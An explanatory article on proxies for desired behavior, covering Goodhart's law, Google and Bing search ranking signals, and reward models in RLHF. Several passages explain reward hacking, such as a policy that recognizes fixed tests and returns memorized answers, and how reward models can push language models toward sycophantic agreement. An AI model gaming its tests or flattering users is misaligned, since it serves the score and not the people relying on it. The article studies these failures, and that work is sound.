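# Hand-built and learned proxies for desired behavior

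## What a proxy is and the two ways of making one

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a target, which is something they want but cannot measure directly. Search engines, social media feeds, content moderation systems and the training of AI models all depend on proxies, because computers can sort, filter or learn only from the numbers they have, and nobody has a number for "useful" or "worth reading". Engineers can write a proxy by hand, as a formula or a set of rules, or they can use a program to fit a model to examples of good and bad cases. The fitted model may be hard for anyone to read. Companies use both methods, often in the same product.

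### Target and proxy in web search

A search engine should put the most useful page first. Usefulness depends on what the searcher had in mind and what happened after they read the page. The company running the engine observes neither, but it can count links between pages and clicks on results.

*The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine* (Brin and Page, 2012, a reprint of their 1998 paper) describes the prototype of Google built by its two founders. The prototype gave a page a high score, called PageRank, if many pages linked to it or if a few high-scoring pages did. Brin and Page justified PageRank by how well it matched "people's subjective idea of importance". PageRank is a proxy for that idea, which is the target.

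Clicks are evidence from the searchers themselves. In Google's *Ranking* (2023), slides that later became an exhibit in a US antitrust case, the engineer Eric Lehman told colleagues, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." Lehman explained that Google watched how people reacted to a page and took a positive reaction to mean that the page was good. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* dates the talk to the end of 2016.

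Searchers' reactions are hard to interpret. Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), another exhibit, describes starting with a small set of results that people have already judged, observing how searchers respond to the good and bad ones, and using those patterns to guess at the quality of everything else. The guesses are only statistical. Someone who clicks on three results has probably found three bad ones, since that many clicks suggest a hard query. A result's position also affects how often people click it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes an early Google signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked it, and that favored results already at the top. The same notes describe clicks as easy to manipulate and "a poor proxy for enhancing user experience".

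### Goodhart's law

A link carries information about a page so long as people make links for their own reasons. Once rankings depend on links, and money on rankings, people have other reasons to make them. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (In that maxim the "target" is the number people chase, in other words the proxy, and not the thing they wanted in the first place.)

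Several different things can cause the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- Regressional: choosing items by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors, so a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets a team that plays worse than its height would suggest.
- Extremal: pushing a proxy to extreme values can carry it out of the range where it tracked the target, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit and so stops predicting damage.
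- Causal: changing the proxy directly need not change the target, even if the two normally rise and fall together, and a teacher who alters pupils' marks has taught them nothing.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own adapt to the proxy, as in the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the British bounty on dead ones.

Real cases often mix these. *PROXIMA* (2026), on the metrics companies use in online experiments, gives the example of clickbait, which raises click rates but lowers users' satisfaction. The failure is causal if a site's own editors write the misleading headlines, and adversarial if outside publishers write them to climb a ranking. The adversarial case needs a different remedy because the publishers will respond to it.

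Learned proxies can fail in the same ways. A reward model, for example, is trained on human or AI judgments to score another model's outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how one might learn to treat answer length as a sign of quality, since informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

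None of this makes every proxy harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation between proxy and target does not show that maximizing one will maximize the other, and also that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target. In the simplest model, a lot depends on the shape of the errors. Write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the target and ξ is an error unrelated to it. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, the expected value of the target, given a proxy score of m, is

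E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(ξ)).

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a page that scores 4 has an expected usefulness of 2, and a page that scores 6 has an expected usefulness of 3. The scores overstate the usefulness of both pages, but the higher-scoring page is still likely to be more useful, so continuing to select for higher scores still improves expected usefulness.

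Now suppose one page in a thousand has bought fake clicks worth 100 points, regardless of its quality. Those pages fill the top of the list, and on average they are no more useful than a page picked at random. Choosing pages that score 4 would work better than choosing the pages with the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a more general result. Proxy and target become negatively correlated among the top scores when errors follow a power law, so that huge ones are rare but not negligible, and have a heavier tail than the target. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful if the target has the heavier tail, but it becomes useless and then harmful as the errors' tail grows heavier. The practical difficulty is that designers have the least data about the tail of the distribution.

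Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by scoring its attempts, applies this kind of selection automatically and at great scale. The program, called the policy, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then makes actions that received more reward than usual more likely, and this cycle repeats many thousands of times. With a language model, an action might be a whole answer. The model writes eight answers to a question, a scorer rates each, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The scorer may be a hand-written check or a reward model. Either way, training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, and the target affects that search only through the reward. If the reward is for passing a fixed set of tests, a program that recognizes those tests and returns memorized answers gets the maximum reward. Researchers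 use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the proxy in a way that does not serve the target.

The optimizer's capability also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for an idealized agent, that unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what its designers want, a sufficiently capable maximizer brings about a worse outcome than it would have with no such information. The paper also proves that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, an imperfect reward of this kind leaves things better than before. If this carries over to real training, a reward could work well for a long time and then fail because the model had become more capable, even though the reward hadn't changed.

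*On Goodhart's law* gives a reason to doubt that either way of making proxies avoids these problems. Its results suggest that the harmful version can arise with essentially any algorithm, including one that uses no machine learning, in a complex environment that the algorithm modifies.

### Four choices in making a proxy

"Hand-built" and "learned" describe a whole system only loosely, because its makers face four separate choices and can settle each one by hand or through learning. A filter that catches spam comments on a news site is one example.

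Engineers have to choose the proxy's inputs. They might use measured properties, called features, such as the number of links in a comment and the age of the account that posted it. Or they might feed the raw text to a neural network, which during training forms its own intermediate measurements that nobody named or chose.

A learned proxy also needs examples with labels. A label is the judgment attached to an example, such as "spam" or "not spam". A site's staff can assign labels by following written guidelines. The site can also infer them from readers' behavior, for instance by labeling every reported comment as spam, or have another model produce them. A hand-written formula can run without labels, but testing whether it works requires some.

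A weight sets how much one input counts. An engineer can set the weights by hand, giving, say, three points per link and two for a new account. Regression, a statistical procedure, instead finds the weights that best reproduce the labels. A large neural network does something similar with billions of weights, none of which has a meaning on its own. Hand-set numbers can remain for a long time in otherwise elaborate systems. PageRank, for example, contains a constant, the damping factor, that Brin and Page "usually set" to 0.85.

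The threshold is the score at which the system changes its decision, such as holding a comment for review at ten points. Engineers can set it by judgment or have a program find the lowest score at which 95% of the held comments in a test sample are spam. Even with the program, a person has to choose the 95% target.

Most real systems combine the two methods. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), engineers choose the data and the form of the curve for most of Google's signals, and a regression supplies the numbers. The social network X (2026) reports in the documentation for its "For You" feed that it removed "every single hand-engineered feature". A neural network now predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or block each post, but the final score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with positive weights for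 likes and negative weights for blocks.

The two terms mark the ends of a range. A hand-built proxy has inputs, a formula and thresholds that people chose and can state. A learned proxy comes from fitting a model to examples or judgments, and nobody wrote its internal rule. A regression on five chosen inputs lies in between. The notes from the call with Kim describe such signals as "hand-crafted", which seems fair, since engineers can look at the curve and change it.

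### Precision and recall

The spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns an item to a category, usually with a probability. Precision and recall measure how well it does. Precision is the share of flagged items that qualify, and recall is the share of qualifying items that the classifier flags.

Suppose the site receives 10,000 comments, of which 100 are spam. The filter flags 80 comments, and 60 of those are spam. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The engineers then lower the threshold, and the filter flags 200 comments, 90 of them spam. Recall rises to 90%, precision drops to 45%, and the number of legitimate comments in the queue rises from 20 to 110.

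Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A filter that flags nothing classifies 99% of the comments correctly, while the low-threshold filter, which catches 90% of the spam, classifies only 98.8% correctly.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the job. Brin and Page wanted very high precision "even at the expense of recall", because people look only at the first few tens of results. A platform searching for credible threats of violence might favor recall instead and pay people to check the extra flags. Precision is also easier to measure. At the higher threshold, a reviewer can measure it by checking the 80 flagged comments, but has to look through the other 9,920, or a large sample of them, to find the 40 that were missed.

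### Opacity and secrecy

In public arguments about algorithms, people tend to mix up three separate questions: who made the rule, whether its builders can understand it, and whether outsiders are allowed to see it. Any combination of answers is possible.

Google's signals are mostly hand-built. Its engineers can read them, but the public can't, because Google keeps the details secret. The U.S. Department of Justice notes record that leaked internal documents named components of the ranking system without giving the curves and thresholds. Google could quickly end this secrecy by publishing the numbers.

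The German credit bureau SCHUFA, by contrast, has made its score easier to understand. The new score runs from 100 to 999 and consists of points for twelve criteria, which anyone can add up. The old one used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, and critics had long called it opaque. Publishing the old formula would probably not have satisfied them. SCHUFA attributes the change to simplification, because the new score uses fewer criteria and people can follow how they affect it. A readable score need not be built by hand, since lenders commonly get the points on a scorecard from a regression on past defaults.

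By contrast, a neural network can be published and still be unreadable. X's release of its feed code in January 2026 comes close to this. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than earlier versions, in which a reader could find preferences for particular posts written out. Any such preference is now inside a trained model. Wiedemann also argues that the model has learned to favor anger, but he infers this from how people behave on the platform, and readers can't confirm it from the code.

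The January release also left out the weightings and the training data. This is ordinary secrecy, which X could fix by publishing more, and in May 2026 it added a small pre-trained model that outsiders can run. But running the model only produces scores, and X's own engineers can't find the rule behind them by looking at the trained network much better than anyone else can. A court or a regulator can order a company to disclose what it knows, but such an order is little use when nobody has the explanation.

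A hand-built proxy is not always easy to understand. A moderation system with several thousand rules, added over ten years by people who have since left, may be as hard to predict as a neural network, even though every line is in plain code.

### Four questions for comparing proxies

Anyone choosing between a hand-built and a learned proxy for a particular job has at least these questions to ask:

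- How far can someone find out what the proxy rewards, and why it gave one particular item the score it did? (This is its auditability.)
- How well does it hold up when people, or a model in training, try to score well without serving the target?
- What does it cost to keep the proxy accurate as its users and the material it scores change?
- When it goes wrong, how soon do the people in charge learn of it, and how precisely can they tell what broke?

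## Signals built by hand: Google's search ranking

Google's web search is an unusually well-documented example of hand-built proxies because of an antitrust case that the US government brought in 2020. Google calls these proxies signals. Each one is a number that scores a page on one property, such as how trustworthy it is or how well it matches a query. Google merges more than 100 raw signals into a smaller number of top-level ones.

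Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, described the stages of a search in testimony recorded in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Google has an index of the pages on which each word occurs, and first uses it to retrieve tens of thousands of pages for a query. It then scores those pages using signals and keeps the few hundred that score highest. Google applies most of its neural networks only after that, to adjust the order.

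### From data to a curve

The fullest account of how Google makes a signal comes from the engineer Hyung-Jin Kim, in call notes from February 2025 published by the U.S. Department of Justice. Kim said that engineers look at data, choose a sigmoid or another function, and work out what threshold to use. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose engineers want a signal based on x, the number of other sites that link to a page. (The numbers here are made up.) They might use

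s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where m is the midpoint, at which a page scores 0.5, and k sets how steeply the curve rises around it. With m = 10 and k = 0.5, a page with 8 links scores 0.27 and a page with 12 scores 0.73. A page with 30 links scores almost exactly 1, so further links gain it nothing. Somebody who buys 3,000 links gets no more from this signal than somebody who buys 30. The curve doesn't stop people from buying the first 30, but it does rule out the enormous errors that do the most damage at the top of a ranking.

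Engineers also have to find m and k. Kim said that in the extreme case someone looks at the data and picks the midpoint manually. For most signals, though, Google runs a regression on data such as the content and structure of pages, users' clicks, and labels from human raters. In the example, raters might judge several thousand pages useful or not useful. The regression would then find the curve that best matches the share of useful pages at each number of links. If it returned the values above, roughly 27% of pages with 8 links would be useful, and 73% of pages with 12.

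So a "hand-crafted" signal can depend heavily on data, but an engineer who dislikes the result can still read the two numbers and change them. Raising m from 10 to 20 would cut the score of a page with 12 links from 0.73 to about 0.02.

Google also combines signals in a way that keeps them readable. According to the notes of a January 2025 call with Nayak, also from the U.S. Department of Justice, each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals. Engineers design the signals so that raising one always moves a page in the same direction. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying scores, so being very weak on any one signal sharply lowers a page's total. If one page scores 0.9 on two equally weighted signals and another scores 1.0 and 0.1, their logarithms add up to −0.21 and −2.30. The gap of 2.09 can be traced to each signal, since the first page loses 0.11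 on one and gains 2.20 on the other.

Nayak demonstrated something similar during the call. He typed the query "james allan umass" into Google and opened an internal debugging window that listed the ten results, with each result's total score and its score on every top-level signal. Another view compared any two results signal by signal, so someone with access to the tool could see why one page outranked another.

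Google has about 16,000 raters, whose scores are used to test a new curve and provide some of the data for fitting it. In an example Nayak gave, raters have already scored the results for a set of 15,000 queries. An engineer changes a curve, runs the queries again, and sends the raters only the results they haven't seen. This gives a new value of IS (information satisfaction), Google's main measure of search quality. The process takes little enough work that Google had run 616,386 such experiments, according to a chart shown in court.

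IS is itself a proxy. According to a 2019 Google slide read out in court, performance which "rocks metrics may not impress users", because a user may have years of experience with a topic while a rater has a few minutes. Nayak agreed that this could happen with particular users but said IS tracked helpfulness well across users as a whole.

### Links, words and clicks

PageRank is the best known of Google's signals. In Brin and Page's original formula, a page A that has links from pages T1 to Tn gets the score

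PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)).

C(T) is the number of links from page T, and d is the damping factor, usually 0.85. Each page in effect divides its score among the pages it links to. If a page with a score of 6 links to A and two other pages, it contributes 0.85 × 6/3 = 1.7 to A's score. A page with a score of 2 that links to A and nineteen others contributes 0.085. Every score depends on other scores, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

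The signal still called PageRank seems to work differently. In 2025, Kim described it as a single signal relating to a page's distance from a known good source, and as one input to a broader quality score. This is probably harder to fake, because anyone can create a thousand pages that link to each other, but getting close to a trusted site requires a link from somewhere near it. According to a court document quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2025), Google derives most of its quality signal from the webpage itself.

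Kim named three other signals as fundamental, which Google abbreviates to ABC: anchors (links from one page to another), body (the words in the document), and clicks (historically, how long a user stayed on a page before going back to the results). Google combines at least these three into topicality, or T*, its measure of how relevant a page is to a query. The approach descends from older formulas such as Okapi BM25, which credits a page for containing the words of the query, with more credit for rare words and less for each repetition. Engineers revised topicality constantly until about 2020 and have revised it less since.

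Navboost, one of the click signals, records how often people clicked each page for each query over the past 13 months. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* quotes testimony from Eric Lehman, by then a former Google engineer, that Navboost is not a machine learning system and that "you can think of it as just a giant table". It is an unusual hand-built signal because people chose what to count but the entries come from users' clicks. An engineer can look up any entry.

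A Google newsletter from August 2014, which came up during Nayak's cross-examination, shows the sort of diagnosis this allows. People who searched for "Norton Pub" on a desktop computer meant the publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub. Among phone users, the first and third most clicked results were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which didn't help people elsewhere. Navboost deals with this by counting clicks separately by place and device, but it can't help with a page that nobody has clicked.

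### Content farms and the quality score

A page can be on topic and still be worthless. In the late 2000s, several companies made a business of publishing such pages. Kim recalled that content farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Nayak said that advertisers built large sites full of useless content to appear in search results and show ads to visitors. Google had been judging a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, which wasn't enough to keep content farms out of its results.

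Kim started a page quality team around 2008, when the problem appeared, to work out which sources were authoritative. Google's current quality score, Q*, measures trustworthiness. It depends mostly on the site rather than the query, although Google adjusts it in some cases. For a narrow technical query, for instance, a more technical site may do better than a good general one.

The content farms are a clear case of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and Google's ability to understand its own signals did not prevent the problem. Knowing how the link signal worked presumably helped Google see why the farms ranked well, but Google still spent years working on new signals, and the problem never went away. In 2025 Kim said that page quality was still what people complained about most, and that AI was making it worse.

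### Why Google wanted to read its own signals

Kim said Google built most signals by hand so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". Engineers can find the signal responsible and change how it treats unusual cases, including ones that have drawn attention in the press. Nayak gave the example of the query "did the Holocaust occur". News reports said that the top result came from a Holocaust denier, and Google changed its ranking so that reliable results appear first. An engineer also modified the early signal that compared clicks with appearances, so that it no longer favored links for already being at the top.

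Kim contrasted this with Microsoft, whose search engine Bing relies on machine learning. He said Microsoft builds very complex systems that optimize a function, and when something goes wrong it is hard to know where to look or how to fix it. He said deep learning had made this worse, and he considered Google's approach a big advantage over Bing.

Readers have reason to be careful with this account. Google's lawyers took part in both calls while the company was resisting an order to share data with competitors. The notes repeatedly mention how easily a rival could reverse engineer the signals from Google's click logs without doing the work. It suited Google to describe its ranking as the product of long manual effort. Kim was also describing a competitor's system from the outside. Nayak, asked under oath about Microsoft, said he had never worked there and had heard that it used a lot of machine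 learning.

Kim's claim about Google's own signals is easier to believe, because evidence from before the dispute over data also supports it. He overstated it slightly by naming only two learned systems, RankBrain and DeepRank, as exceptions to hand-crafting. The notes of Nayak's call list a third, RankEmbed, among the company's primary signals.

### Learned models that Google did not fully trust

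Google had a machine-learned ranker long before it used one for its search results. The blog post *Machines versus humans at Google* (glinden, 2008) quotes Anand Rajaraman's account of what Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had told him. By that account, Google's best learned ranker was by then as good as the hand-tuned formula on the company's own quality metrics, and sometimes better, but Google still used the formula. KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008) adds that the learned ranker ran in parallel and gave very similar results.

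Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, since the experts who had made the formula believed they could beat a learned model. The other was a fear that a learned model would make catastrophic errors on searches unlike anything in its training data.

This is a third-hand report, but the second reason makes sense, because rare failures barely affect an average score. If a ranker returned nonsense for one query in 10,000, a test set of 15,000 queries would contain only one or two examples, but a search engine that handles a billion queries a day would serve 100,000 pages of nonsense daily. The search team believed that a formula with a few understood parts was less likely to do something bizarre on a strange query, though Norvig's account doesn't include a test of that belief.

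Google began using deep learning in ranking in 2015, with RankBrain, which may adjust the scores of the top 20 or 30 results. Google runs it on only those results partly because running it on hundreds would take too much computing power. DeepRank followed, using BERT, a language model that takes account of word order and context. Google trains both systems on clicks and queries, then refines them with raters' scores. RankEmbed works earlier in the process. It represents queries and pages as points in the same mathematical space and retrieves pages that lie close to the query, including some that a word-by-word lookup would miss.

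These models can pick up patterns that no engineer would think to write down. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* reproduces an internal slide showing that pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title ranked too low for queries that begin with "dr". The 15,000-query test set held a couple of relevant cases, while the click data held about a million. According to the same presentation, a million ratings are more than enough for tuning curves, but they give only a "low-resolution picture" of how people use the results. An engineer could add a rule for veterinarians once somebody had noticed the problem, but there must be many small problems like it, and somebody has to notice each one.

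Google accepted models it understood less well because they improved its results. An internal newsletter credited DeepRank with "significant relevance gains". But the idea of turning ranking over entirely to deep learning, raised in a 2019 presentation, was rejected because deep learning was "still a black box". Nayak said in court that handing everything to such a system would be risky and would make it "very hard to control". He was confident that DeepRank had learned something about language and about the world, but said he'd be "hard-pressed" to be more precise. Google therefore adds the models' scores to those of the older signals, and still uses the older signals to select most of the pages that the models score.

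The evidence on Norvig's worry about unusual queries is mixed. Nayak's call notes describe RankEmbed as very fast and good on common queries but liable to perform poorly on rare ones, while the 2019 presentation credited RankBrain with identifying what people want from rare queries. Performance on rare queries probably depends more on the particular model and its training data than on whether the model is learned.

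Google has also tried to recover some of the lost readability. Kim described a system called eDeepRank, which tries to break signals based on language models into components that engineers can inspect, though he said he didn't know much about the details. Nayak reported that Google could decompose DeepRank's output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining these predicted signals with the traditional ones gave better results than before. If this works well, engineers regain some of their ability to debug rankings. They can see, for example, that a page scored highly because the model rated it as on topic, but not why the model rated it that way. Neither set of notes gives a figure for how much of DeepRank's output the components preserve.

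### How learned ranking did at Bing

Microsoft adopted learned ranking early on. Microsoft Research's *RankNet*, a retrospective by the researcher Chris Burges, describes how Bing's predecessor adopted a neural network of that name in the mid-2000s. Human experts rated a large number of pages for particular queries. The training program then took two pages at a time and adjusted the network to raise the higher-rated page's score and lower the other's.

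RankNet gave significantly more relevant results than the previous ranker, and it trained in a couple of hours on one machine instead of several days on a cluster. But it treated every misordered pair alike, although a mistake at the top of the page matters much more than one near the bottom. Microsoft's next version, LambdaRank, weighted each pair by how much swapping the two pages would change a measure that emphasizes the top results. LambdaMART applied the same idea to decision trees, which sort pages through a series of yes-or-no questions. A group of LambdaMART models won a 2010 Yahoo contest for which 1,055 teams had registered.

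This is good evidence that learned rankers work, but it doesn't test them against hand-built ones. The ranker that RankNet replaced was also a trained model, though limited to linear formulas, and the Yahoo contest compared learned rankers with each other. The closest thing to a direct comparison is still Norvig's report of a near tie inside Google.

Microsoft chose machine learning partly to save labor. Frédéric Dubut, a program manager at Bing, argues in Search Engine Journal's *How to Build Your Own Search Ranking Algorithm with Machine Learning* that a company using machine learning doesn't need to hire experts on every topic, because a model that has learned what good football and baseball sites have in common can recognize a good basketball site. Dubut also warns that a model can memorize its training examples and then do badly on new queries, so Bing tests it on rated pages left out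 of its training. Since the ratings might not capture what satisfies users, Bing also watches how people behave once a new version is live.

Bing's ranking also relied partly on handwork. Two Bing representatives guessed at a conference that machine learning made up more than 90% of the core ranking algorithm (Search Engine Roundtable, 2019). But the model had hundreds if not thousands of inputs, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Hundreds Or Thousands Of Features In Their Search Ranking Models* (2019), and a large part of the ranking team's work was to engineer new ones and retire those that had stopped mattering. Bing's engineers let the training program choose the curve for each input, which Google's engineers did themselves.

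Statements by Bing's staff largely support Kim's claim about auditability. Fabrice Canel of Microsoft said that nobody really knew the weights of individual signals because machine learning set them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Does Not Know Its Ranking Signal Weights* (2020). Dubut, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2019), said that anyone who uses machine learning in a product has to be comfortable with a model that will occasionally get things wrong. Google's search team was not comfortable with that in 2008. These statements don't show that Bing took longer to repair its failures, which is the part of Kim's claim that matters most in practice.

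The quality of the two search engines doesn't settle the question either. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid Google users to try Bing. The users' opinion of Bing improved, and many preferred to keep using it. In a summary for ProMarket, the same researchers say that Google's quality is higher but that people overestimate the difference. Google also has far more users and has invested more in its index, so even a precise measure of the gap wouldn't show how much of it came from hand-crafted signals. Still, a learned ranker can evidently support a search engine that many people are happy with. That seems hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Kim's argument, that a system nobody can read would gradually become unmanageable.

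### What is known of the ranking in 2026

The court found in August 2024 that Google was an illegal monopoly, and decided on remedies in September 2025. Both sides have appealed. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument as of October 21, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed that day. The remedies would give competitors some of the data behind Google's signals, but not the curves. For RankEmbed, they cover the training data but not the model or the signals it produces, PPC Land reports.

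Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, opposed the disclosures in an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). Reid said Google still relies on proprietary page quality and freshness signals when it decides which pages to collect. Reid's main technical objection concerned the spam score that Google assigns to each page. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity", Reid wrote, because spammers who obtained the scores could buy or hack sites that Google considers low-risk and fill them with spam. Google had an interest in making this argument, but the attack is plausible, and it illustrates a drawback of readable signals, since anyone who obtains them can use them.

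Learned signals have spread beyond the results page. Google's Gemini app, a chatbot, looks things up through a service called FastSearch. In testimony reproduced by the US Department of Justice, Reid agreed that the app relies on a subset of Google's search ranking for these lookups. Nayak's call notes cite FastSearch as a demonstration of how good RankEmbed is.

The most detailed descriptions of Google's signals are almost two years old, and the balance may have shifted since. In January 2025, Nayak said that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, giving language models a larger role in retrieving and ranking pages and in displaying the results. One obstacle was the time these models take to run.

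## Proxies learned from human judgments: reward models

Google's engineers could build signals by hand because they could name things worth counting, such as links, words and clicks. Nobody has a formula for some other qualities, such as the clarity of an explanation, but most people can tell a clear explanation from a muddled one when they see the two side by side. A reward model can learn from those judgments.

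### The simulated backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs to do things that people can recognize but can't necessarily demonstrate. One example was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that began by moving at random. From time to time a researcher watched two clips of its movements, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the training algorithm used its predictions as the reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again.

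The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, gives the formula:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide).

Backroll is the speed of the backward rotation, effort measures how hard the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving, and backslide is the speed of travel backward. The formula worked, but OpenAI found the resulting flip "a lot less elegant". The researchers compared the two flips by eye, so this is weak evidence that the learned reward was better. The formula has the advantage that anyone can see it contains nothing about landing. Someone would have to run experiments on the neural network to learn whether it rewards a clean landing.

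Learned rewards also did well on tasks that already had a reward function. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. For a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than comparisons generated from the true reward, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but that bonus was less useful.

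Designers of a learned reward still have to choose its inputs. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Hopper learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons, using a reward model whose inputs included earlier movements. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because it couldn't count rotations.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers of language models use the same method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model already trained to imitate good answers, and collect pairs of answers to many prompts. Annotators, or sometimes another language model, mark the better answer in each pair. The developers then fit these choices with a reward model, which is usually also a language model, altered to read a prompt and an answer and output one number.

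In the last step, the developers train the original model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty helps preserve what the model could already do.

In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost with one to add up the primes below 20. A short program can check whether the model's answer to the second is 77, so training on math and code often uses no reward model. The request for an explanation has no single correct answer. Developers still use a large amount of RLHF on the newer reasoning models.

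To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the probability of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the annotator did choose A, the loss for that pair is

loss = −ln P(A preferred to B).

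Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen B instead, the loss would be −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all pairs. For this pair, it raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so pairs the model already predicts correctly and confidently have little effect. Bing's RankNet learned from pairs of pages in much the same way.

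Adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Each comparison also carries very little information. An annotator may weigh correctness, tone, safety and clarity, but the reward model receives only the overall choice, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out. Because annotators also make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps a few errors from pushing the scores to extremes.

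### How unintended features get in

Training a reward model reinforces any feature that helps predict the annotators' choices, whether or not it was their reason for choosing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

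Suppose a very simple reward model's only input is whether an answer contains a list, and it adds a bonus b if so. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when sigmoid(b) = 0.655, which gives b = ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64. This bonus comes from fitting the annotators' choices, and nobody set it deliberately. Perhaps annotators chose the answers with lists because they were more complete, and careful writers happen to use lists. A real reward model takes the whole text as input and could learn to reward completeness instead. But a list is much easier to detect, so some of the bonus is likely to remain.

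Collecting more of the same judgments doesn't solve this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes a reward model with unlimited data and enough capacity to fit it. If annotators lean toward answers that affirm what the user believes, the reward model that best fits their judgments also favors agreement, and training a language model on that reward can make it more likely to agree with users.

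Written guidelines for annotators may not prevent a reward model from favoring sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers while following the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see this weight because, unlike most reward models, theirs was a weighted combination of named traits.

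Annotators also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result led the researchers to leave the "slightly better" pairs out of their tests.

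*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that annotators' inconsistency is partly systematic, so collecting more labels would not fully average it out. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose researchers did some of the annotation themselves, concludes that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined" and questions whether a single reward model can represent so many different people.

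Other leanings come from the language model that a reward model is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama did so for words about achievement and ability, such as "success".

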